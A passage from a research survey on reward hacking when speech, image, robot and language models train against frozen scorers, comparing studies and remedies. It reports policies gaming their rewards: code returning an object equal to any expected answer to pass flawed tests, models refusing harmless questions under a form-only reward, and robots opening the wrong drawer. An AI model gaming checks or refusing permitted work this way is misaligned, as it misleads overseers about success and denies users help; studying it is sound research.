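*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, from Alibaba, counters this with a reward for length:

$$r_{\text{length}} = -\frac{|L_i - L_{\text{median}}|}{L_{\text{median}}}$$

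$L_i$ is the length of one recording, and $L_{\text{median}}$ is the median length in the group of recordings made from the same text. If the median is 10 seconds, a 12-second recording loses 0.2. The term removes much of the benefit of being slower than the rest of the group. It can't correct a policy that has already slowed down everywhere, because the median length rises too.

A second term rewards variety. It adds the average difference between a recording and the others in its group to the standard deviation of its pitch. The effects on word error rate in English were small:

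| Training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.07% |
| Recogniser reward | 5.40% |
| With the length term | 5.28% |
| With the length and variety terms | 5.58% |

The length term prevented the slowing and slightly improved accuracy. Adding the variety term made accuracy slightly worse, but the paper reports, without figures, that this version did best in subjective evaluation. The lowest error rate didn't produce the best speech in the Korean result either. The variety term has its own weakness, because a voice that wavers at random also has a high standard deviation of pitch.

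A more accurate scorer doesn't necessarily prevent changes in output length. In the Japanese experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training with phonetic transcripts reduced misreadings, but without a KL penalty it also more than doubled the length of the outputs within a few thousand steps. Training with ordinary transcripts changed the length only moderately. With a penalty of 0.04, the outputs of the policy trained with phonetic transcripts stayed at almost exactly their original length, and automatic measures of sound quality did not fall.

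*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports that a speech model gained reward by ending its recordings abruptly. The researchers reduced the problem by gradually increasing how strongly the reward favoured some outputs over others and by controlling the learning rate.

Slowed speech is mainly a blind spot inherited from the recogniser, which can transcribe a slow recording entirely correctly. Adding a length term works because it makes the reward depend on the recording's length, but it protects only the property that developers thought to measure.

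### Emotion scores, quality scores and the limits of transcription

Adversarial exploitation is easier to find when the scorer rates something less definite than words, such as emotion. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a speech generator to express emotions by passing gradients back through a reward model. The generator learned to add acoustic artifacts that raised the emotion score but made the speech sound worse. Training the reward model to be more robust reduced the problem, and listeners then rated the speech higher for both emotion and naturalness. The generator had been exploiting mistakes in the original reward model, which a recording with real emotion would not need to do to score well.

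*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure with models that predict how listeners will rate a recording. Training on a single predictor drove its score towards the maximum, but independent judges and human listeners rated the speech lower.

These predictors had been trained mostly on speech with audible defects. On an older collection full of such defects, UTMOSv2 matched people's preference in 90 percent of pairs of recordings. On speech from four commercial systems, it did so in only 53 percent of pairs, about as often as a rule that always picks the longer recording.

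Recognisers reach a ceiling on clean speech as well. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports that its recogniser reward began to fluctuate late in training and became less informative about further progress. Whisper made no word errors in 72 percent of the commercial recordings that Asonitis and colleagues tested. When two recordings differed in their number of errors, listeners were no more likely than chance to prefer the one with fewer errors.

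Disagreement among listeners may explain some of that ceiling. Asonitis and colleagues repeatedly split the 15 people who had judged each commercial pair into two random groups. The groups' majority choices agreed only 53 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the older speech. A better scorer might still find preferences that most listeners share, but there may be few left to find in recordings this similar.

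## Experiments that vary the size of the scorer or the policy

Most experiments with frozen scorers use one policy and one scorer. If training goes wrong, the policy may have become too capable for the scorer, or the scorer may have been poor to begin with. Changing the size of one model while keeping the other fixed helps to tell which explanation is right. Larger scorers have usually trained better policies. Larger policies have hacked their rewards more than smaller ones in some experiments, less in others, and about as much in one.

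### Larger CLIP models as rewards

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with CLIP as its only source of reward. The reward at each moment was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a rendered image of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched the results and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

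The robot learned five of the eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100 percent success rate. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of attempts and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, which would be a capability ceiling. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the robot's feet are round.

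They then repeated the kneeling task with four sizes of CLIP. The robot learned to kneel every time with the largest and never with the other three. Yet agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels improved smoothly with size. The researchers measured this agreement on labelled pictures with the EPIC distance, which for a task of this kind is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and a label of 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else. Perfect agreement gives 0, and no correlation gives about 0.71.

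The robot probably succeeded suddenly because training pushes the policy towards the pose with the highest score, whereas a correlation averages over many poses. A scorer can improve steadily on average while still rating some other pose above kneeling, and the robot kneels only once kneeling scores highest. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the labelled pictures which CLIP model would work.

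The researchers ran each model size only twice, and the smallest model also had different training data from the other three. The cause of the 0 percent success rate is also unclear. The policy may have found a pose that CLIP scored too highly, or the scores may have varied too little to guide it.

The simulator's colours and camera position mattered as well as size. With the original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36 percent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 percent. CLIP learned from web images, so it presumably scores pictures more reliably when they resemble photographs.

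*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja et al., 2023) found a more gradual effect. Its policies had to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house. The reward was 1 if CLIP, comparing the requested goal with other possible goals, gave the requested goal a probability above a threshold for the current view. Larger versions of CLIP, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, made fewer errors on recorded attempts, and the policies trained with them achieved more of their goals. CLIP's reward was always somewhat higher than the true reward, but the two rose together. The researchers saw no reward hacking in the amount of training they did, though longer training might have produced some.

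CLIP-style scores work less well when success depends on contact. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. When the only reward was the image's similarity to a sentence describing the task, the arm learned none of them. In the window-closing task, it moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In the door task, it went straight to where the gripper would be after opening the door. Both movements are a mild form of exploitation, because they make the scene look more like success.

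Adding such a score can even make a correct reward less useful. The arm succeeded in 37 percent of attempts when its only reward was a 1 for completing the task. It succeeded in 28 percent when the reward also included the score from LIV, an image-text model designed for robots, and in 38 percent when it included CLIP's score instead. These averages come from five runs per task, so the drop with LIV may be partly chance. Fu and colleagues expect larger models to reduce the imprecision but not eliminate it.

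### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Many newer robot rewards come from vision-language models that watch a video of the attempt, but these models still mistake failures for successes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave a full score of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel, and only 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer correctly. *VLAW* (2026) found that a judge with 4 billion parameters, when answering "yes" or "no", judged attempts successful too often, although it also missed 7 of 22 real successes. *FailBench* (2026) compared thirteen failure detectors and linked their errors to difficulty telling visible movement from physical contact, which was also the problem with the window handle.

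Training amplifies these mistakes. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, with its own specialised scorer. The general-purpose models failed mostly because policies hacked the reward with behaviour that looked like progress. When the specialised scorer failed, it more often detected that the robot had not succeeded, but its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. A better scorer can therefore reduce reward hacking and still limit what the policy learns.

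In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how exploitation can grow while a robot improves at its task. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Two frozen vision-language scorers, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, supplied the rewards in separate runs, and the simulator recorded which drawer the robot opened. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent.

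| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer, with the other drawers reset | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

The Robometer run would have seemed to be going well from the success rate alone. Robometer also looked accurate before the run, with an AUC of 0.85 for telling successes from all failures. But its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54, close to guessing. A success test from Robometer's published training method accepted 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures and only 73 percent of real successes.

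The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty explains the result. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and the remaining attempts, in which the robot mostly achieved little, about 0.18. Training therefore replaced ineffective attempts with successes and wrong-drawer failures in nearly equal numbers. For the last row of the table, the researchers rescored each attempt after digitally returning the other drawers to their original positions. The wrong drawer then earned no credit, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures nearly vanished. This is good evidence that the scorer's mistake caused the problem.

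Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to a second task, stacking a red cube beside a decoy. Before training, they used it to predict which of three arrangements would lead to exploitation of Robometer. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the decoy in 20 percent of attempts before training and 69 percent after. In the other two, training eliminated the error.

The problem carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials before training, 24.2 percent after training on Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on true completion.

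The policy in these experiments had about 250 million parameters and RoboReward-8B has 8 billion, so the scorer was roughly 30 times larger. A policy can exploit a scorer without being more capable than it, because it only needs to produce some behaviour that the scorer overrates. The untrained robot already produced one such behaviour, opening the wrong drawer.

### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring how scorer size affects overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of the outputs throughout training, which would take a great many human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the human raters with a language reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model. The researchers used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then trained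 policies against the frozen proxies. The gold model also scored the policies' answers during this training, but those scores were not used to update the policies.

In every case the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score fitted these formulas, for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning respectively:

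$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. Each method has its own values for both. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

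Setting the derivative to zero shows that, for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. Larger proxies had nearly the same $\alpha$ as smaller ones but a lower $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold score by about a third, from 1.36 to 1.79. It also moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, so the policy can move much further from its starting point before quality declines.

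Size mattered partly because it made the scorer more accurate. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, even if one was larger and the other was trained on more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data.

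The researchers also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using a proxy with 12 million. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the small proxy, so a fivefold change in relative size made almost no difference to overoptimisation. This is the most direct evidence that the scorer's quality matters more than the difference in size between scorer and policy, though it comes from just two policy sizes and from language models that are now old.

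A KL penalty had no lasting benefit in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. In the Flow-GRPO image experiments, by contrast, the penalty preserved qualities that the detector did not measure, without lowering the reward.

The reinforcement-learning formula also applies to methods that train on preferences without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula fitted quality, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length, so they may be more vulnerable to shortcuts that take no skill.

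### Larger policies with a fixed judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with more sizes and a different kind of scorer. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt, and a frozen language model chose the better one. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, learned from votes on Reddit stories. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the gold judge's choices. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while "Answer-Only" judges chose immediately.

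With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, larger policies reached their best quality sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130, the 4-billion one near step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of training. The largest policy peaked highest and then declined. This pattern is consistent with more capable policies exploiting a fixed scorer sooner.

But the early peak disappeared with the Answer-Only judge, which was the same size as the other judge and came from the same model family. The 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450 and finished with the highest rating in the study. The difference in size between policy and judge was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only one policy declined early. Because the judge was half the policy's size, the result resembles weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained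 on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model.

Increasing the judge's size also helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak Elo rating rose from 1488 with a 4-billion Answer-Only judge to 1719 with a 14-billion one, a gap at which the higher-rated policy wins about 79 percent of comparisons. The pattern was less regular for Thinking judges, as the 8-billion judge produced a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion one.

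A judge's accuracy on existing stories poorly predicted how good a policy it would train. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but Answer-Only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier version of one Thinking judge, with 79.2 percent accuracy, also trained a better policy than the final version, with 82.3 percent. Razin and colleagues had likewise found that a worse scorer can have higher accuracy on a standard dataset.

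All these ratings depend on the gold judge, which is an Answer-Only model and may share the preferences of the judges that did well. A different and much larger judge preferred the Answer-Only results in 42 of 80 comparisons, no better than chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy opened with the same line. The gold judge compares one pair at a time, so, like HPS, it doesn't penalise repetition across stories. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from policies exploiting the gold judge's weaknesses.

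### Two opposite trends in reward hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs, using the share of tests a program passed as the reward. The test software had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on a complete set.

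After training, hacks made up 8 percent of the programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had similar rates. In the main run with 14 billion parameters, the share of programs passing the flawed tests rose to 86 percent, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 49 percent and then fell to 12 percent. All sizes had the same training budget, so the smallest model might have found the loopholes with more training.

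Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse trend. Their policies were vision-language models that received pictures with questions and had to answer the harmless questions and refuse the risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged which responses were hacks, such as refusing a harmless question.

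| Policy size | Hacks, form-only reward | Hacks, reward with answer keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Most of the improvement with the form-only reward came before the policy reached 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, the judge rated 54.9 percent of responses worse than those of the same model before reinforcement learning. It classified only 18.3 percent as hacks, so at least 36 percent of responses had become worse without being hacks. Adding the answer keywords to the reward reduced the share of worse responses to 26.4 percent, so changing the reward helped considerably even with the largest policy.

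The researchers also tried rewarding mentions of what was in the picture, again by matching keywords. Hacking was slightly higher at every size than with the answer-keyword reward, because a policy could name objects without basing its answer on them. On questions about charts, they had a vision-language model check the visual evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. The tasks differed as well as the checkers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the checker. If the same model also graded the chart results, as it did the safety results, the improvement may partly reflect training on the grader's own judgments.

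### Why the results disagree

The experiments that varied policy size differ in what supplied the reward and in what the researchers measured:

| Study | Source of the reward | Measure | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Language reward model | KL divergence at the peak | Almost none |
| Raychev and colleagues, Thinking judge | Language model | Training steps to the peak | Earlier peak |
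| Raychev and colleagues, Answer-Only judge | Language model | Gold rating | Better throughout |
| Beigi and colleagues | Test program | Share of hacks | More hacking |
| Yao and colleagues | Mostly written rules | Share of hacks | Less hacking |

Of these rewards, only the check on charts came from a perception model. CLIP and the robot scorers are also perception models, but the experiments with them either varied the size of the scorer or kept the sizes of both the scorer and the policy fixed.

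The opposite trends in hacking probably reflect how much skill the exploit required. To fool the test software, a policy had to write working code that exploited a particular loophole, and the smallest model may rarely have managed it. But any model can refuse to answer, and a small policy that struggles to interpret the picture has little else to try, whereas a larger one may be able to satisfy the rule and still give a useful answer. This explanation also fits the finding that smaller policies rely more on simple features such as length. It is still a conjecture, because nobody has varied the difficulty of the exploit while keeping the task and the measure the same.

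The update rule also affects the trend. Yao and colleagues ran an extreme test in which only one exact refusal phrase earned a positive reward. With the DAPO algorithm, hacking fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 percent at 8 billion, but with RLOO it stayed at 67 to 68 percent.

An earlier peak need not contradict the finding that policies of different sizes peak at the same KL divergence. If a larger policy moves further from its starting point with each update, it will reach a given divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues' surviving KL records are too unreliable to check this. But faster learning can't be the whole explanation, because the largest policy did not peak early with the Answer-Only judge.

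The policy's starting quality also matters. A strong policy has more quality to lose, so its outputs can get worse even if they contain few outright hacks. Hong and colleagues' image experiments are a rare case in which policies of two sizes were trained against the same perception models. Under HPS, the smaller generator became more realistic and the larger one less so. They ended up similarly realistic, as they would if HPS had pushed both towards the same glossy style. Training on the object detector had a similar but smaller effect. But both generators became more realistic with the judge ORM, so a larger policy does not always lose quality when it trains against a frozen scorer.

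## Trials of remedies: what keeps a weak scorer usable

A developer with a weak scorer can restrain the policy, make the scorer harder to fool, switch to a larger scorer, retrain the scorer as the policy changes, or do without an external scorer. Most of these remedies target exploitation. Removing an inherited blind spot or raising a capability ceiling is harder because it requires information that the original score doesn't contain.

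### Penalising only suspicious outputs

The KL penalty preserved picture quality in the Flow-GRPO experiments, but it slowed training because it applies to every departure from the reference model, including improvements. GARDO, designed by He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to departures that look like scoring errors.

GARDO compares the proxy's ranking of each picture with the rankings of two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Let $w$ be the share of the batch that a picture outscores according to one scorer. The picture's *uncertainty* is

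$$U = w_{\text{proxy}} - \frac{w_{\text{aesthetic}} + w_{\text{ImageReward}}}{2}$$

Suppose a picture outscores 95 percent of the batch according to the text reader, but only 30 percent according to the aesthetic predictor and 40 percent according to ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.35, which gives 0.60. The KL penalty applies only to the roughly 10 percent of pictures with the highest uncertainty. The two extra scorers help select these pictures but contribute nothing to the reward.

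GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy at least every 100 updates. To encourage variety, it multiplies each picture's advantage, when positive, by the picture's distance from the most similar one in its group, as measured by the vision model DINOv3.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for 2,000 steps with each method:

| Method | GenEval | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
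|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary penalty of 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the reward of the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, though HPSv3 still ended below its starting value. The ordinary penalty gave better preference scores but a much lower reward. Liu and colleagues' original penalised run eventually reached 0.95 without losing picture quality, so GARDO's main benefit is faster training.

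Some plateaus come from the penalty rather than the scorer, though a developer who sees only the result with the penalty might blame the scorer. In a separate test, the policy trained on counts of one to nine objects and then had to draw ten. It succeeded 9 percent of the time with an ordinary penalty of 0.04, 28 percent with no penalty and 38 percent with GARDO.

Replacing the reference model builds any exploit the policy has already learned into the new reference. According to the formula for the optimal policy, if training reached the optimum before each replacement, twenty replacements at a penalty of 0.04 would have the same effect as a single fixed reference with a penalty of 0.002. Real runs stop well short of each optimum, but the reference still provides less protection as training continues. When the researchers extended a run on the text-reader reward from 600 to 1,400 steps, text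 accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, below the untrained model's 9.70.

The gain in variety also depended on the training algorithm. With DiffusionNFT instead, GARDO raised the HPSv3 preference score to 12.17, but variety fell to 14.6. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern of rising preference scores and falling variety when generators collapsed onto one glossy style.

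GARDO needs little extra compute for images because both extra scorers are small, though He and colleagues leave open whether it would scale to video. It targets exploitation, and it can protect against a blind spot only if the extra scorers detect the defect. Hong and colleagues' test of clean and deformed pictures showed that they would often miss deformed bodies.

### Smoothing the reward

The exploits that gradient methods find are often fragile, and a slightly different picture loses the extra score. That is why FuseDream averaged CLIP's score over altered copies. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use the worst nearby score instead of an average:

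$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $r$ is the scorer and $\rho$ is the size of the allowed change. Finding the true minimum would be slow, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It also makes a small worst-case change to the generator's weights. The policy then gets the most reward for pictures whose scores stay high under both changes.

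Smoothing helped most clearly when it was added to AlignProp, an existing gradient method, to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS. AlignProp alone raised HPS from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a sign of exploitation. With smoothing, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore reached 21.53. Because HPS rose much further with smoothing, the benefit did not come simply from slowing the policy down.

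Gains from smoothing were small where the original method already worked well. On Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after training with ReFL, and 22.41 after training with ReFL plus smoothing.

Kim and Sim also measured how sharply the reward changed around the generated pictures during one training run. Sharper rewards correlated with lower PickScores (correlation −0.80). Many quantities change together as a policy overtrains, so the correlation alone doesn't show that sharpness causes the damage. The improvement after smoothing is better evidence that it does.

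Smoothing needs no new labels or scorers, but it requires additional gradient calculations for each update and works only with scorers that have gradients. It also can't remove an error that covers a wide range of pictures, because tiny changes to the pixels don't remove flaws such as oversaturated colours or a cat's fifth leg.

### Larger and newer scorers

A better scorer could help with all three failure modes. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this at ByteDance with scorers of 1 to 26 billion parameters, all built from the same family of vision-language models. Each scorer receives a new picture and a good reference picture for the same prompt. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the new picture is better.

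People then checked whether pictures from the trained generators contained what 240 prompts specified. The accuracy column gives the share of picture pairs from outside sources that the scorer ranked correctly.

| Scorer size | Accuracy | FLUX.1-dev, human score | Seedream 3.0, human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
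| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The Seedream results are some of the best evidence for a capability ceiling. The smallest scorer raised the human score by less than one point and the largest raised it by almost eleven, so the generator could have improved much more than it did with the smallest scorer.

FLUX.1-dev got most of its benefit from the 2-billion-parameter scorer. When the scorer grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, the full Seedream model gained 3.2 points, while a version with about a fifth of its parameters gained only 1.8. Stronger generators may therefore need stronger scorers, although three generators are too few to establish a rule.

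Wu and colleagues also claim to have resolved reward hacking. Their evidence is that the larger scorers' scores stayed widely spread late in training, while the smaller scorers' scores bunched together. Bunched scores can indicate that a generator has collapsed onto one kind of picture. But a wide spread doesn't show that the highest-scoring pictures are the best ones, and the human raters checked only whether pictures showed what the prompt asked for, so they could have approved glossy or deformed ones.

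Other evidence makes the claim doubtful. *DiT-Reward* (2026) builds a scorer from the internal representations of an image generator. During Flow-GRPO training, the score rose from −0.94 to 5.06, but the pictures eventually developed stiff, front-facing faces and invented details. Training with a second reward model for comparison led to reward hacking at a similar stage. Ban and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter preference scorer also failed when used alone.

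Developers now often combine a large preference scorer with explicit checks. In the recipe that Ban and colleagues developed at Arena, a language model first turns each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. A vision-language judge answers them for each picture, and separate detectors look for known exploits. If $z$ is a picture's preference score relative to the batch, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the preference reward becomes

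$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

A garbled sign with $z = 1.5$ therefore gets 0, and one with $z = -0.5$ stays at −0.5. A picture gets no bonus for passing the detectors, so the policy can't raise its reward just by learning to satisfy them.

The checklist supplies information that the preference score lacks, such as whether every requested object is present, so it can reduce blind spots as well as exploitation. The detectors work only against exploits that someone has already noticed. All these checks use the same Qwen model on which the team built its preference scorer, so the checks and the scorer may share errors. The recipe helped Ideogram-4, the stronger generator, less than it helped FLUX.2-dev. Ideogram-4's rating rose by only 20 points, from 1204 to 1224 (±13).

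### Scorers that keep learning

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called R2M to update a language reward model during training, to keep it accurate as the policy changes. While the policy writes an answer, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. R2M feeds these numbers to the reward model, and a small added component combines them with what the reward model computes from the answer itself.

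After each policy update, R2M takes the answers with the highest and lowest rewards in each group and trains the reward model to score them further apart. A second training term spreads out the scores within the group, because they tend to bunch as the answers become more alike. R2M updates only the added component and the final scoring layer. Keeping the large language model inside the reward model frozen limits the extra computation.

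The main test with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline. The figures are win rates adjusted for answer length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer retrained, no internal states | 31.0% |
| Internal states added, no retraining | 24.4% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

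Both parts were necessary. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of preference pairs also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 percent, so the policy's internal states apparently contained useful information about quality.

This is surprising because R2M receives no new human labels and learns from its own rankings. If an exploit gets the highest score in a group, the update trains the reward model to favor it even more. R2M may therefore correct errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it has no obvious way to correct an error that the reward model makes every time.

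Retraining on outside examples avoids that problem. *The Image as Its Own Reward* used the newer generator Qwen-Image to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. Whenever the policy's pictures scored higher on average than the references, the researchers treated this as a sign of hacking and retrained the last layers of PickScore's image network to prefer the references. In 70 percent of comparisons, human raters preferred the resulting generator to one trained by Flow-GRPO on the frozen PickScore.

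A second version replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a general vision model, and trained only a small classifier on top of it to tell the references from the policy's pictures. People preferred the resulting pictures to the original generator's for aesthetics 72.4 percent of the time.

A scorer trained this way can learn any visible difference between the two sets of pictures, including defects that PickScore ignores, so it can reduce both exploitation and inherited blind spots. But the policy now learns to imitate Qwen-Image, and the scorer still cannot detect flaws the two generators share. The references also put a new limit on quality, because if the policy's pictures became better than Qwen-Image's, their scores could trigger the same retraining, which would teach PickScore to prefer the worse pictures.

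Training is also less stable when the reward changes. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports this instability for a model that plays chords to accompany a musician. The scorer learned to distinguish the model's chords from those in a dataset, which countered reward hacking.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes two further problems in language models. The scorer can lose its ability to recognise old faults, and the policy can then return to them. The paper's method mixes older outputs into the scorer's training data and pauses the scorer's updates while its accuracy is high. Cieślak and Łubiński likewise found that their verifiers stayed accurate only when the training data included the older policy's failures.

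Fresh human judgments are the most direct source of new information. Two rounds of them were enough to avoid the monotone speech that Shin and colleagues got from a recogniser reward. They cost more, and people have to supply them again as the policy changes.

### The generator as its own scorer

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, removed the external scorer altogether. Their method, SOLACE, adds random noise to a finished picture in the compressed form that the generator works with. It then asks the generator to predict that noise, given the same prompt. The reward is

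$$r = -\log(\text{MSE} + \delta)$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the prediction and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. An accurate prediction counts as confidence in the picture.

SOLACE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67, while preference scores barely changed. Forty people gave about 3,600 answers comparing the resulting pictures with the original generator's, and favoured SOLACE for both realism and match to the prompt. These modest gains show that a generator can improve without a better model to judge it.

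A generator trained with SOLACE can't exploit an outside scorer's errors, but it can exploit SOLACE's own reward. Noise is easy to predict on a blank surface, and in some settings the generator collapsed into producing textureless pictures. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent this. Kim and Cho avoided it by training only on the last 60 percent of the drawing steps and keeping the usual prompt guidance on while generating pictures.

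The new blind spot is any error the generator makes confidently. A generator that regularly draws six fingers may predict the noise on a six-fingered hand very well, and the reward would then reinforce the mistake. Kim and Cho found no loss of variety and no loss on a benchmark of rare object combinations, but they measured both with CLIP, which would probably miss an extra finger. At a higher resolution, ImageReward fell from 1.15 to 1.00 and HPS from 0.305 to 0.283, although GenEval and text accuracy still improved.

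Kim and Cho also applied SOLACE after training on PickScore. GenEval recovered from 0.54 to 0.77, but PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73, about two thirds of the way back to its original 22.34. They describe this as a mild trade-off that alleviates reward hacking. It may equally mean that SOLACE undid much of the earlier training, good and bad.

### Judging a remedy with similar scorers

Many of these results rest on other automatic scorers. He and colleagues list five "unseen" measures for GARDO, but two of them are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and GARDO penalises pictures that these two rank low. Their scores therefore hold up partly by design. PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 are more independent of the method, but PickScore and HPSv3 were both trained on people's choices between pictures and may give high scores to the same styles.

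Suppose each of three judges prefers a flawed picture 40 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three prefer it in about 6 percent of cases. If they share the same bias, all three may prefer it in 40 percent of cases. Adding similar judges would then make the evidence look stronger without improving it much, as happened in Wang and colleagues' training run on PickScore.

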